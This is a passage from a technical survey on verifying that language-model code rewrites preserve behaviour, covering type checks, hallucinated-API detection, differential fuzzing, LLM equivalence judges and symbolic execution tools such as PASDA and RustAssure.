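A checker that forbade every conversion from `bytes32` to `uint256` would reject valid code that uses one. It needs an additional rule that gives `uint256(e)` the type `uint256` whenever `e` has type `bytes32`.

Explicit conversions also show how little a type can guarantee. Suppose `a` is a two-byte sequence containing 0x1234, and a program needs a four-byte integer. Solidity allows two routes:

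```
uint32(uint16(a))     // 0x00001234
uint32(bytes4(a))     // 0x12340000
```

Integers gain zeros on the left when they are widened, and byte sequences gain them on the right. Widening a byte sequence and then converting it to an integer can therefore give a different number from converting it first and then widening it. Both expressions have type `uint32`, so a rewrite could replace one with the other and change the number without breaking any type rule.

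### Applying rules to a model's guesses

Similar rules can combine a model's predictions about different parts of a program. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *ReSym* to recover variable names, types and record layouts from decompiled C and C++. They trained two copies of StarCoder 3B, a small open model from 2023. One predicts the names and types of variables, and the other which field of a record the code reads at a given memory position.

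A single function rarely uses every field of a record. One function might read positions 8 and 28, and another position 16. ReSym uses logic rules to work out which variables in different functions have the same type, and then pools the guesses about them. One of the rules is:

```
DataFlow(F, V1, V2)        TypeGrouping(F, V1, G)
--------------------------------------------------
             TypeGrouping(F, V2, G)
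```

ReSym puts two variables in the same type group if a value flows between them within a function. Other rules carry the grouping from a caller to the function it calls, except for functions such as C's `memset`, which fills any kind of memory, so two variables passed to it need not share a type. ReSym recognises these functions when their callers use the same memory in incompatible ways, such as one reading eight bytes from position 0 and another reading four bytes from position 4.

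A separate filter discards guesses of the wrong size, such as an eight-byte pointer type for a two-byte variable. When the remaining guesses for a name disagree, ReSym picks the one that shares the most words with the others. Among `bufferSize`, `mySize`, `mySize` and `buffer`, it chooses `bufferSize`, although `mySize` appears more often.

Xie and colleagues counted a field as correct only if both its position and its size were right. *Precision* is the share of predicted fields that were correct, and *recall* is the share of real fields that the system found.

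| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 74.9% | 16.8% |
| Models with logic rules | 72.9% | 28.9% |

The rules helped ReSym find many more fields but slightly lowered its precision, because a variable in the wrong group spreads its errors to the others. Xie and colleagues did not measure the effect of the size filter on its own. The reasoning took only 0.6 seconds per program on a standard set of command-line tools. However, more than a quarter of the predicted fields were wrong, so the resulting code still needs to be compared with the binary.

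### Enforcing types while the model writes

A type checker can also work during generation. A language model writes code in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. As *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) sets out, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones so far. Constrained generation removes the tokens that would make a valid program impossible. With L as the set of well-typed programs and p as the text so far, token t stays available only if some continuation s exists such that

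p t s ∈ L

Unfinished code is harder to type-check than finished code. Suppose a model has written `const n: number = "abc"` in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Ending the statement there with a semicolon would be a type error, because `"abc"` is not a number. A full stop would be fine, because the model may go on to write `"abc".length`, which is a number.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that does this for TypeScript. The system more than halved compilation errors across a range of models writing, translating and repairing code, and more of the programs worked correctly.

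A constraint must never remove a token that a correct program needs, so it has to allow doubtful cases. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) therefore built a detector of invented function calls in unfinished Python programs that was designed to miss errors rather than raise false alarms.

Constraints can also hide a mistake instead of preventing it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues wrote grammars that allow only the functions and parameters listed in a library's documentation. In one example, a model had to draw a horizontal chart and used `use_line_collection`, a parameter the installed library did not have, so the code would have crashed. With the grammar, the model used real parameters and the code runs, but the chart still isn't horizontal.

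The grammars lowered the share of correct programs from the open model Qwen3 8B on all three sets of programming problems, for instance from 34.2% to 29.9% on the data-science problems in DS-1000. Two smaller models improved on some sets and got worse on others. Generation also slowed from about 22 to 35 seconds per answer. The better results for TypeScript suggest that types are a more useful constraint than grammars derived from incomplete documentation, though the two experiments used different languages and tasks.

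### Checking that functions and libraries exist

A static check can find calls to functions that do not exist by comparing each call with a list of what the library offers.

In *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) built such a check for five Python libraries. It parses the code, collects the imports and calls, loads each imported library and lists its public functions. It flags calls to functions that are not on the list, such as `pd.read_exel`, and calls that lack an import. A few other rules flag contradictions, such as using `read_excel` to open a `.csv` file.

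They tested it on 200 short programs written by GPT-5, of which 161 contained an error of the kind the system targets. It flagged 141 of these and none of the 39 correct programs, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 87.6%. Recall was 98% for missing imports and 85% for misspelled functions, but the system caught only one of the three contradictions. Checking all 200 programs took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

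The perfect precision was measured on only 39 correct programs, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 7%. The 161 faulty programs were made to contain these errors, so the recall may not carry over to ordinary code.

The system also corrects errors by substituting the closest real name, which fixed 124 of the 161 programs. Some of the other corrections substituted a real name that was still wrong. For example, the system changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a program that needed `np.mean`. A correction like this in a rewrite would turn an obvious error into a hidden one.

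*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) applies the same idea to Android programs that a model has moved from one API version to another. It builds its list from Android's official specification, including the functions that each class inherits. The specification leaves out internal functions, so a call to one fails the check even if it works.

General-purpose tools do less well. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran the Python type checkers Mypy and Pyright on programs that six models wrote from descriptions. The tools detected 14% to 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the problem set. The researchers then examined 200 failures from each problem set by hand to see whether the tools had flagged them for the right reason and whether any static tool could have.

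| Problem set | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a static tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Many of the failures that static checks could not catch came from vague task descriptions, for example ones that did not specify what kind of data the function would receive. A rewrite starts from existing code, which usually makes such details clear, so static checks may be able to catch a larger share of the failures in rewrites. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

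False alarms were also common. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs for BigCodeBench that Pyright flagged contained an error. A simple remedy for rewrites is to run the tool on both versions and count only new warnings, which excludes those about lines the model left alone.

The list of functions must match the installed version of the library. Older versions of the charting library Matplotlib accepted `use_line_collection`, so the same call can be right on one machine and wrong on another. A package that exists can still be unsafe, because attackers can publish malicious packages under names that models often invent. It is therefore worth having a person review any rewrite that adds a library the original did not use, even if the library exists.

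### Limiting what a rewrite may change

The checks so far could run on the rewrite alone. Other static rules compare the rewrite with the original and reject changes the task does not require. A signature rule requires every public function to keep its name, parameters and return type. An import rule forbids new libraries, and a call rule requires the rewrite to make the same calls to outside code as the original. The call rule would catch the `save` function that lost its call to `validate`.

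These rules can also reject correct rewrites. A model asked to remove duplicate code may replace two identical calls with one call inside a loop, and a model asked to speed up code may rightly drop a call whose result is never used. It is safer to inspect a rewrite that breaks a call rule, and to reject it outright only when the task does not allow the change.

A rule can also follow data through the program. In *Bolo* (2026), a system that prepares AI models for use in databases, coding agents write the programs that run those models. Some of these programs passed the earlier checks even though they ignored their input and just printed a few messages. Bolo now requires a path in the code from the input to a call that runs the model, and from there to the output.

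The strictest rule allows only new names, and it can prove that behaviour is unchanged. The checker replaces each local name with a number in order of first appearance and compares the results:

```
def cost(p, n):                    # original
    return p * (n + 1)

def cost(price, count):            # rewrite
    return price * (count + 1)

def cost(v1, v2):                  # both, after renumbering
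    return v1 * (v2 + 1)
```

If the renumbered versions are identical, the model has changed only names. This proves that behaviour is unchanged only if no code elsewhere depends on the old names. In Python, a caller may write `cost(p=3, n=4)`, which fails if the model has renamed `p` or `n`, so parameter names are part of a function's signature.

Limiting what the model writes has a similar effect. ReSym uses its models only to predict names, types and fields, which it inserts into the existing code. The models therefore cannot drop a statement or alter a condition, although a wrong field can still change what the code appears to do. Xie and colleagues also trained StarCoder 3B to rewrite whole decompiled functions, and 68 of the 100 outputs they examined changed the program's meaning.

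### Languages with stronger and weaker rules

Static checks catch more in some languages than in others. Rust's compiler determines the type of every expression before the program runs, and it requires a `match`, which chooses between cases, to cover all of them. If a variable can be `Red`, `Amber` or `Green` and the model's rewrite omits `Amber`, the code does not compile unless the `match` has a catch-all case. Python does not require every case to be covered, so the program can run and do nothing when it reaches a missing one.

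Type annotations are optional in Python, and by default Mypy skips the body of any function without them. Pyright infers many types without annotations, but it has trouble when types depend on data. In the pandas library, for example, an operation on one column of a table can return a different type from the same operation on two columns. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also describe a call that passes a list of pairs to a NumPy function that accepts only a flat list. NumPy's type descriptions do not record that restriction, so neither tool reports the error.

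Type checkers in any language reject some harmless programs. They have to finish on every program, so they approximate. For example, Mypy reports an error when code adds a number to a string, even on a line that can never run.

### Well-typed but wrong

Even in a strictly typed language, a rewrite can follow every rule and still be wrong. An example contract in the Solidity documentation moves tokens with a function that takes two addresses and an amount. A model could rewrite the call like this:

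```
_transfer(sender, recipient, amount);     // original
_transfer(recipient, sender, amount);     // rewrite
```

Swapping `sender` and `recipient` makes the tokens move in the wrong direction, but the premises of the call rule still hold because both arguments have type `address`. The code also parses and compiles, the function exists, and the signatures, imports and list of calls are unchanged.

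Programmers can prevent this mistake by giving the two values different types. In Rust, they can wrap one address in a type called `Sender` and the other in a type called `Recipient`, and the compiler rejects the swap. This works only in code that already uses separate types for such values, and most code does not.

The renumbering check would detect the swap, since `v1, v2` becomes `v2, v1`, but it also rejects every rewrite that does more than rename. For a rewrite that restructures the code, running both versions is easier. A single nonzero transfer between two different accounts is enough to expose the error.

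## Quick comparisons: random values, fuzzing and a second model

After the static checks, the next step is to compare what the two versions compute. Symbolic execution can do this thoroughly, but it can be slow and works poorly on complicated code. Three quicker methods are calculating with random numbers, running both versions on many generated inputs, and asking another language model whether the versions behave the same. These methods catch many errors, but each misses some kinds.

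### Calculating with random numbers

Raw decompiler output often doesn't compile, so there may be nothing to run. Hu, Liang and Chen (2024), in *DeGPT*, describe a comparison that works anyway. Their tool, DeGPT, cleans up the output of the decompiler Ghidra with GPT-3.5. That model is long out of date, but the check does not depend on it. The check is called *Micro Snippet Semantic Calculation* and has five steps:

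1. List the paths through the function. A loop counts as a branch, so a path either skips the loop's body or goes through it once.
2. Give every variable, and every memory location that the code reaches through a pointer, its own random number. Both versions share these numbers, so `a` starts with the same value in each.
3. Follow each path statement by statement and update the numbers as the code would.
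4. Whenever a path calls another function, log the call with the current values of its arguments, and use a new random number as its result.
5. Compare the two versions. The logged calls must match, and on each path so must the returned values and the non-local variables, which are those that outlast the function.

Suppose a model removes a temporary variable and forgets a pair of brackets:

```
def price(a, b):           # original
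    t = a + b
    if a > b:
        log(t)
        return t * 2
    return b

def price(a, b):           # rewrite
    if a > b:
        log(a + b)
        return a + b * 2
    return b
```

With the random numbers a = 71 and b = 38, the check produces these results:

| Path | Version | Logged call | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| through the `if` | original | `log(109)` | 218 |
| through the `if` | rewrite | `log(109)` | 147 |
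| past the `if` | original | none | 38 |
| past the `if` | rewrite | none | 38 |

The calls match, but the first path returns 218 in one version and 147 in the other, so the check rejects the rewrite. It ignores the missing `t` because local variables disappear when the function ends.

The check uses a random number as the result of each call, so it doesn't have to follow long chains of functions. Hu and colleagues also argue that the model had no basis for changing a call, because its input didn't include the code of the called functions. The check therefore rejects a rewrite for any difference in the log. Like the static call rule, it catches dropped calls but also rejects some harmless edits.

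DeGPT makes only one kind of edit at a time because the check matches variables by name. If the model renamed `a` to `width` while simplifying the code, the check could not match the two. DeGPT therefore has the model simplify the structure first and compares the result with the previous version. It then has the model add comments, and finally rename variables. In the last step the model supplies only a list of old and new names, so it cannot change anything else.

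### How often the random check is wrong

Hu and colleagues tried DeGPT on 620 decompiled functions from programming exercises, command-line tools, an audio library and the Mirai malware. The model marked 606 for simplification. The check rejected 133 of the simplified versions (22%) and accepted the other 473.

Hu and colleagues examined 80 of these verdicts by hand. The check had rejected 27 of the edits, and 17 of those did change behaviour. It had accepted the other 53, and three of those changed behaviour. It was therefore right in 67 of 80 cases (84% accuracy) and caught 17 of the 20 edits that changed behaviour (85% recall).

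The recall is probably too high because the sample contains too few accepted edits, and missed errors can only occur among those. Rejected edits made up 34% of the sample but only 22% of all proposals. If the error rates in the sample hold for all 606 functions, the check accepted about 27 harmful edits and rejected about 84, which gives a recall of 76%. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only three misses. False rejections were more common, as 10 of the 27 rejected edits in the sample were harmless.

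Of the 13 wrong verdicts, three came from the model changing names and types while simplifying, and one from it replacing hexadecimal numbers with the corresponding characters. Hu and colleagues attribute the other nine to problems in their implementation, including parsing errors and trouble with pointers.

DeGPT is no longer the best tool for improving decompiled code. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *FidelityGPT* that their own system achieved a "corrected fix rate" of 64%, compared with 37% for DeGPT. This rate measures how well the tools repair a decompiler's faults, not how well they detect harmful edits.

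### What the random check misses

The published algorithm stores the values and calls for each path but not the path condition, so it would miss the error at x = 100 caused by writing `x >= 100` instead of `x > 100`. With 7,193 as the random number for x, each version has one path that returns 7,188 and another that returns 7,193. The results match, so the algorithm accepts the rewrite. It would also accept `x < 100`, which gives the wrong result for every input except 100.

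Hu and colleagues' slides on DeGPT describe the same procedure, again without conditions. The released software could still do more than the published algorithm, but its page, *Optimizing Decompiler Output with LLM* (2024), describes it as a "bare version with the core component" and doesn't explain the check.

Using the random number to choose a branch would not help much, because 7,193 leads to the same branch in both versions. Comparing the conditions as text would wrongly reject `b < a` as a replacement for `a > b`. A proper comparison has to work out which inputs satisfy each condition, as symbolic execution does.

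Treating loops as branches hides other errors:

```
def total(values):         # original
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result += v
    return result

def total(values):         # rewrite
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result = v
    return result
```

The original code adds up the values, but the rewrite returns only the last one. If the loop runs once or not at all, both return the same result, so the rewrite passes the check.

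Two different expressions can also give the same result on random numbers by accident. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, and they never saw it happen. They are right about sums and products. The expressions `x * x` and `3 * x` agree only when x is 0 or 3, and a random number from a large range will almost never be either. Accidental agreement is more likely with whole-number division. For example, `x // 2 * 2` equals `x` whenever x is even, so a rewrite that confuses the two would pass about half the time.

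This makes the check non-deterministic, so the same rewrite can pass one run and fail the next. Saving the random numbers makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't correct a wrong verdict. Repeating the check with fresh numbers is more useful. After 20 runs, the chance of missing the division error falls to about one in a million. Repetition doesn't help catch the errors in conditions and loops, which pass every time.

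### Differential fuzzing

When both versions can run, *differential fuzzing* avoids these problems by executing the real code, including its conditions and loops. A fuzzer generates an input, runs both versions on it and compares the results, then repeats this thousands or millions of times. Any input that gives different results is a counterexample to the claim that the versions are equivalent. Dristi and Dwyer used this method to find altered behaviour in refactored Python.

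The comparison must cover all observable behaviour, and Gao and colleagues criticise tests of decompiled code that look only at inputs and outputs. A short Python function shows how easily such a test can miss a change:

```
def smallest(values):      # original
    return sorted(values)[0]

def smallest(values):      # rewrite
    values.sort()
    return values[0]
```

Both versions return the smallest value, but the rewrite also reorders the caller's list. To detect this, the fuzzer has to check the list after each run. It must also give each version its own copy so that neither can change the other's input.

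Files, databases and global variables need the same treatment. Each version should start from the same state, and the fuzzer should compare the state each leaves behind. The fuzzer must also make several calls on the same object to catch deleted state, as in `next_id`.

Some programs give different results each time because they read the clock or use random numbers. Running the original twice on each input helps detect this. If the two runs differ, a difference between the original and the rewrite isn't evidence of a behaviour change until the clock and the random numbers are controlled.

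### Finding rare inputs

The error at x = 100 affects a single value, so random inputs will probably miss it. If x is a 32-bit integer, it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The chance that one million uniformly random inputs include 100 is

1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.023%

Random testing would need about three billion inputs for an even chance of finding the error. Trying every value is better for a function this small. It takes 72 minutes at a million runs per second, and it proves the two versions equivalent if they never differ. At the same rate, trying every value of a 64-bit integer would take more than 580,000 years.

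If 2,000 random inputs reveal no difference between the original code and the rewrite, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of inputs generated in the same way would reveal one. This is good evidence against an error that affects many inputs, but not against one that affects a single input in four billion. That limitation matters more if real users supply that input more often than a random generator does.

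Choosing inputs well helps much more than adding more of them. One simple method is to collect the constants in both versions and test each one along with its neighbours. Here the constant is 100, so the fuzzer tries 99, 100 and 101 and finds the error at once. Zero, negative numbers, empty lists and the largest possible integers also help, since programmers and models often fail to handle them. Very large numbers can expose overflow, as in the decompiled grid function.

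A *coverage-guided* fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps inputs that reach something new, and makes new inputs by slightly changing the ones it kept. Suppose an error appears only when a message starts with the letters `GET`, and the program checks them one at a time. Three random bytes spell `GET` once in 16.8 million tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps an input starting with `G`, then one starting with `GE`, needs only a few thousand tries if it changes one byte at a time.

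Coverage does little to help a fuzzer find x = 100, because the inputs 50 and 150 already reach every line of both versions. Some fuzzers solve this by recording the two values in each comparison. When x is 150, such a fuzzer records that the program compared 150 with 100. It then replaces 150 with 100 in the input and finds the counterexample on the next run.

This trick fails when the program transforms the input before comparing it. If the code compares a hash of x with a constant, copying the constant into x doesn't make them match. Structured inputs are also difficult because random text is almost never a valid program or network address, so most runs would end with an error before reaching the code that handles valid inputs. The fuzzer then needs real examples to modify or a generator that builds valid inputs, and with a generator it will miss any error that depends on a feature the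 generator leaves out.

### Asking a second model

Asking a language model whether two versions are equivalent takes a single prompt. This works on code that does not compile and requires no test inputs or description of the language, but it is hard to know how far to trust the answer.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* introduced CETBench, a test for this, in 2025. The part of the test most like a rewrite starts with two copies of a correct Python program from a programming contest and makes one to five random edits to them. Each type of edit has a harmless and a harmful form. For example, negating the condition of an `if` and swapping its two branches preserves behaviour, but negating the condition alone does not.

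| Model | Harmful edits detected | Harmless edits recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.5% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 90.5% |

The three small models score well in the last column because they call almost every pair equivalent. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, still accepted 7% of the harmful edits and rejected 9.5% of the harmless ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its detection of harmful edits from 81% to 65.5%. Training on similar examples helped the small models a lot. Qwen2.5-Coder's detection rate, for example, rose from 30.5% to 82.7%.

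Models had more trouble when the programs looked different. Given pairs of independently written solutions to the same problem, with only harmless edits, GPT-5.1 recognised 55% of the pairs as equivalent. Models may therefore be poor judges of rewrites that replace one algorithm with another. However, the models did not see the problem descriptions, so they couldn't know which inputs were permitted. Two correct contest solutions may well behave differently on inputs that the contest rules out, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

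Newer results are higher, at least for the larger models. In October 2026, Saghatchian and colleagues gave five models 4,500 pairs from SCRBench, their collection of edited Python programs. Each pair differed by up to five edits, at most one of which changed behaviour. The models had to decide whether the programs were equivalent and, for pairs that were not, name the edit responsible.

| Model | Correct verdict | Named the responsible edit |
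|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% |

Mistral-Small often detected that a program had changed without correctly identifying the change, so it may point a developer who wants to fix the rewrite to the wrong line. GPT-4.1-nano had the opposite bias to the small models in CETBench. It correctly classified 99% of the altered programs but only 12% of the equivalent ones, so using it as a filter would reject most good rewrites. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy from 88% to nearly 100%, in contrast to the result for GPT-4o.

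The high scores are less impressive because both collections keep a harmful edit only if it makes at least one existing test fail, and a developer with those tests would catch the error anyway. The collections leave out the errors for which a second check is most useful, such as the faulty rewrites in Dristi and Dwyer's study that passed every test. SCRBench's edits are also fairly obvious. One changes every `<` in the program to `>`, but none changes `>` to `>=`.

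### Checking the model's argument

A model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to check its argument too. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 questions about equivalence, most of them from real code reviews. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro read the code and explained its answer. The model then turned the relevant code into a list of simple facts, such as "the value of `a` on line 1 flows to line 6". A conventional logic program used these facts to decide whether the two versions were equivalent.

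The agent was wrong on 8 of the 20 questions, and the logic program caught 6 of the mistakes. In all six, the agent had called two different programs equivalent. In one case the rewrite replaced a call to `has_value()` with the negation of `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed from the names that these were opposites, but they weren't. In another, the rewrite swapped the two halves of a loop condition:

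```
str[i] != 0 && i < len     // original
i < len && str[i] != 0     // rewrite
```

C evaluates the left half of an `&&` condition first and skips the right half if the left is false. The original can therefore read past the end of the string before it checks the length, while the rewrite checks the length first. The agent wrongly reported the two loops as identical.

The logic program rejected all 12 pairs that were different, but it accepted only 3 of the 8 equivalent ones. For example, it treats functions with different names as different, and it failed to match a `switch` statement with an equivalent chain of `if` statements. A filter this cautious would discard many good rewrites, although 20 hand-picked pairs are too few to estimate a rate.

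Even a cautious logic program can give unsafe results, because a language model writes its facts. If the model misreads a line of code the same way in both its explanation and its facts, the program can approve a conclusion that follows from false premises. Sistla and colleagues left checking the facts against the code to future work.

A more demanding approach is to have the model write a proof in a form that a program can check. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this on five recent models. Each claim in such a proof concerns a piece of the original, a matching piece of the rewrite, and how their variables relate before and after. For instance, suppose one program runs `x := x + 1` and the other runs `y := y + 2`. If y = 2x beforehand, then y = 2x afterwards too, because

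y + 2 = 2(x + 1)

The checker tests every claim and also tests whether each step establishes what the next one needs. Informal arguments tend to fail the second test. In one example, the original program resets x and y after finishing each pixel of an image, and an optimised version resets them just before starting the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but argued that x and y always match at the start of the main loop. They can differ there between pixels. In one run, (x, y) was (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version.

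The researchers used 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages, so that the models could not rely on familiar code. When asked only whether the programs in a pair were equivalent, the models were right 91% of the time, but only 56% of their first proofs passed the checker. When the models could use the checker's feedback to revise their proofs, 80% passed, and Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5%.

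The 91% doesn't measure false acceptances, because every pair was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. In another part of the study, the models judged individual claims from their own proofs and accepted 27 of the 411 that a solver had shown to be false, a false acceptance rate of 6.6%. These claims were fairly simple, and the models were current in late 2026.

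An accepted proof is much better evidence than a verdict, but it may cover less than it seems to. Models can leave some claims unproved as assumptions, which the solver checks for only a limited number of loop iterations. On tasks that both models solved, such assumptions covered 7% of the program statements for GPT-6.1 Sol and 77% for GPT-6 Luna. If a proof leaves a whole loop to the solver, the solver could miss an error that appears only after many iterations.

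### Asking for a counterexample

A model's verdict of "different" is easier to use than one of "equivalent", because the model can support it with an input on which the two versions behave differently. Saghatchian and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Miltiadis Allamanis and Pengcheng Yin in which models look for such counterexamples and learn from the results of running the code. This combines a model's ability to read the code and guess where the versions might differ with a fuzzer's ability to test the guess by running them.

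To expose the error at x = 100, the model only has to detect that one version has `>` where the other has `>=`, and propose 100 as a test input. Running both versions on 100 then shows that they behave differently, even if the model's explanation is wrong. If none of the proposed inputs produces a difference, the rewrite may still behave differently on other inputs, even if the model's output confidently describes the two versions as the same.

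## Comparing two versions with symbolic execution

A fuzzer or a second model exposes the error at x = 100 only if it tries that value. Symbolic execution can derive the value from the code, because a solver checks all the inputs that follow a path at once. However, it takes more computing time and requires an exact description of what each instruction does.

### The procedure

The comparison has five steps:

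1. Give both versions the same unknowns as inputs. Global variables and memory that the code reads are inputs too, so they also get shared unknowns.
2. Follow the paths through each version. At each branch, the tool checks whether any input can still satisfy the path condition, and drops the path if none can.
3. Combine each version's paths into a symbolic summary, s for the original and s′ for the rewrite.
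4. Give the solver the formula P ∧ ¬(s ⇔ s′), where P is the condition that the input is permitted.
5. Read the answer. A solution contains an input on which the versions should differ, and running both versions on it shows whether they do. If there is no solution, the versions agree on every path in the summaries. If the solver gives up, the verdict is *unresolved*.

For a function with path conditions c₁ to cₙ and results e₁ to eₙ, the summary is

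s = (c₁ ∧ r = e₁) ∨ … ∨ (cₙ ∧ r = eₙ)

where r stands for the returned value. Every further output, such as a changed global variable, adds one more equation to each bracket.

The formula in step 4 works only if both summaries are complete. Suppose the tool stopped exploring the original before it reached the inputs above 10, but explored all of the rewrite. At x = 11, s is false for every r, while s′ is true for the correct r. The solver then reports a difference that comes only from the missing path. *PASDA* (Glock, Pichler and Pinzger, 2023) describes fixing a bug of this kind in ARDiff, a 2020 equivalence checker for Java. If both summaries lack the same inputs, the formula has no solution for those inputs and the gap goes unnoticed. The tool therefore has to record which paths it left out and compare the versions only on inputs that both summaries cover.

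PASDA, the checker that Glock and colleagues built, constructs a single program that runs both versions on the same unknowns and compares their results at the end of each path, instead of summarising each version separately. It can stop at the first difference, whereas ARDiff has to finish both versions before it compares anything. But PASDA may have to go through every path of the rewrite once for each path of the original.

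Several systems for decompiled code rely on related comparisons. SmartHalo makes one for smart contracts, and *D-LiFT* (Zou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train a model. DeGPT's random-number check roughly approximates such a comparison.

### Memory, arrays and pointers

An unknown integer is simply a row of unknown bits. Memory is harder to represent because the address can be unknown as well. Solvers treat a memory or an array M as a table from addresses to values. Writing v at address a produces a new table, write(M, a, v), and reading from it follows one rule:

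read(write(M, a, v), b) = v if a = b, and read(M, b) otherwise

This rule lets the solver find errors that depend on two pointers holding the same address:

```
int original(int *p, int *q) {
    *p = 1;
    *q = 2;
    return *p;
}

int rewrite(int *p, int *q) {
    *p = 1;
    *q = 2;
    return 1;
}
```

The original returns read(write(write(M, p, 1), q, 2), p), which is 2 if p = q and 1 otherwise. The solver returns p = q as a counterexample to the rewrite, even though the rewrite looks like a sensible simplification.

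Every read may depend on every earlier write, so these formulas grow quickly. Giving each pointer its own block of memory takes less computation. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) does this when comparing C functions with their Rust translations. This method excludes the case p = q, so it adds an unstated condition on permitted inputs that no two pointers overlap. Safe Rust forbids overlapping mutable references, but callers of the C function may pass it the same pointer twice.

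The blocks also need a size. RustAssure follows chains of pointers through at most ten levels. It gives each Rust *slice* (a view of a stretch of an array) 100 elements, so it cannot detect an error that appears only at the 101st.

C and Rust may also arrange the same data differently. The Rust compiler can reorder the fields of a record, so RustAssure adds an instruction to each record that keeps the fields in C's order. A C pointer that may be null usually becomes an `Option` in Rust, which holds either a value or nothing. The tool compares the value inside. A Rust string holds an address and a length, so the tool follows the address and compares the characters.

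COBOL needs a still lower-level model, because a program can store a number as text and later treat the same bytes as a number. Hans, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation*, represent all data as bytes. For example, `PICTURE 999V99` declares a number with three digits before the decimal point and two after it. It takes up five bytes, each limited to the ten codes for digits. If d₁ to d₅ are the digits, the condition `TEMPERATURE > 98.6` becomes

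100d₁ + 10d₂ + d₃ + d₄/10 + d₅/100 > 98.6

The extra detail slows the solver. IBM's *Performance Improvement of Automated Test Input Data Generation by Using Value Concretization*, from 2026, describes reducing this slowdown by replacing some of the unknowns with fixed values. This works for generating test inputs but not for a proof, because the other possible values of those unknowns would go unchecked.

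In decompiled code, the checker may not be able to determine which inputs are pointers. Under-constrained symbolic execution, which David Ramos and Dawson Engler described in 2015, creates memory only when the code first uses a value as an address, so it can start at any function without running its callers. But it can also explore states that the callers never produce, and report differences that no user will see.

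### Replacing called functions with unknown ones

Following every call into the called function multiplies the number of paths, and sometimes the called code isn't available. A checker can instead replace the function with an unknown one, known in the literature as an *uninterpreted function*. The solver may assume only that equal arguments give equal results:

x = y ⇒ H(x) = H(y)

If two versions agree for every possible H, they also agree for the real function. This holds only if the real function is *pure*, meaning that its result depends on nothing but its arguments and that it changes nothing else. Consider a rewrite that removes a temporary variable:

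```
def original(x):
    a = h(x)
    return a + a

def rewrite(x):
    return h(x) + h(x)
```

The verdict depends on how the checker represents `h`:

| Representation of `h` | Original returns | Rewrite returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pure function H | H(x) + H(x) | H(x) + H(x) | equivalent |
| a new unknown for each call | r₁ + r₁ | r₁ + r₂ | different |
| a function of x and the current state m | V(x, m) + V(x, m) | V(x, m) + V(x, S(x, m)) | different |

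In the last row, V gives the returned value and S the state that the call leaves behind, so the rewrite's second call starts from a changed state. If `h` just squares its argument, "equivalent" is correct. But suppose it also counts its calls:

```
count = 0

def h(x):
    global count
    count += 1
    return x + count
```

For x = 10, the original calls `h` once, gets 11 and returns 22. The rewrite gets 11 and then 12, and returns 23. It also leaves `count` at 2 instead of 1. A checker that treats `h` as pure would accept this rewrite.

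Comparing the calls catches the error even if we don't know what `h` does. The original's log is [h(x)] and the rewrite's is [h(x), h(x)]. These logs differ even when the returned values match. For example, if `h` squares its argument and also sends an email, both versions return the same number, but the rewrite sends two emails.

Counting calls is enough here, but it would miss a change of order. If the original calls `check_pressure()` before `open_valve()` and the rewrite reverses them, the number of calls to each function stays the same. The checker should therefore compare the whole sequence of calls, including their arguments, for each pair of paths, one from each version, that the same input can follow.

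Like the static call rule, this comparison rejects some harmless rewrites, such as those that drop a repeated call to a pure function. Developers can reduce these false rejections by listing known pure functions and leaving them out of the log. ARDiff uses call counts less strictly. If an unknown function appears a different number of times in the two versions, ARDiff marks it as a candidate for replacement by its real code, then compares again. *Specification and Inference of Trace Refinement Relations* (2019) describes a method for comparing descriptions of all the event sequences the two programs can produce. When the descriptions differ, the method searches for restrictions or assumptions under which they match, and a developer could then judge whether those are acceptable.

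### RustAssure: one function at a time

Bai and Palit's RustAssure uses a language model to translate C code into Rust one function at a time. It gives the model the definitions each function needs and sends back any compiler errors so the model can try again. It then converts the C and the Rust into LLVM IR, an intermediate form that compilers for both languages can produce, and runs both versions in the symbolic execution tool KLEE.

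RustAssure replaces calls to other functions with unknown results, so it can check a translated function even if the functions it calls do not compile. This is useful because models rarely translate a whole project correctly at once. The comparison covers return values and output parameters but not the calls themselves, so a translation could pass even if it dropped a call that only wrote a log file.

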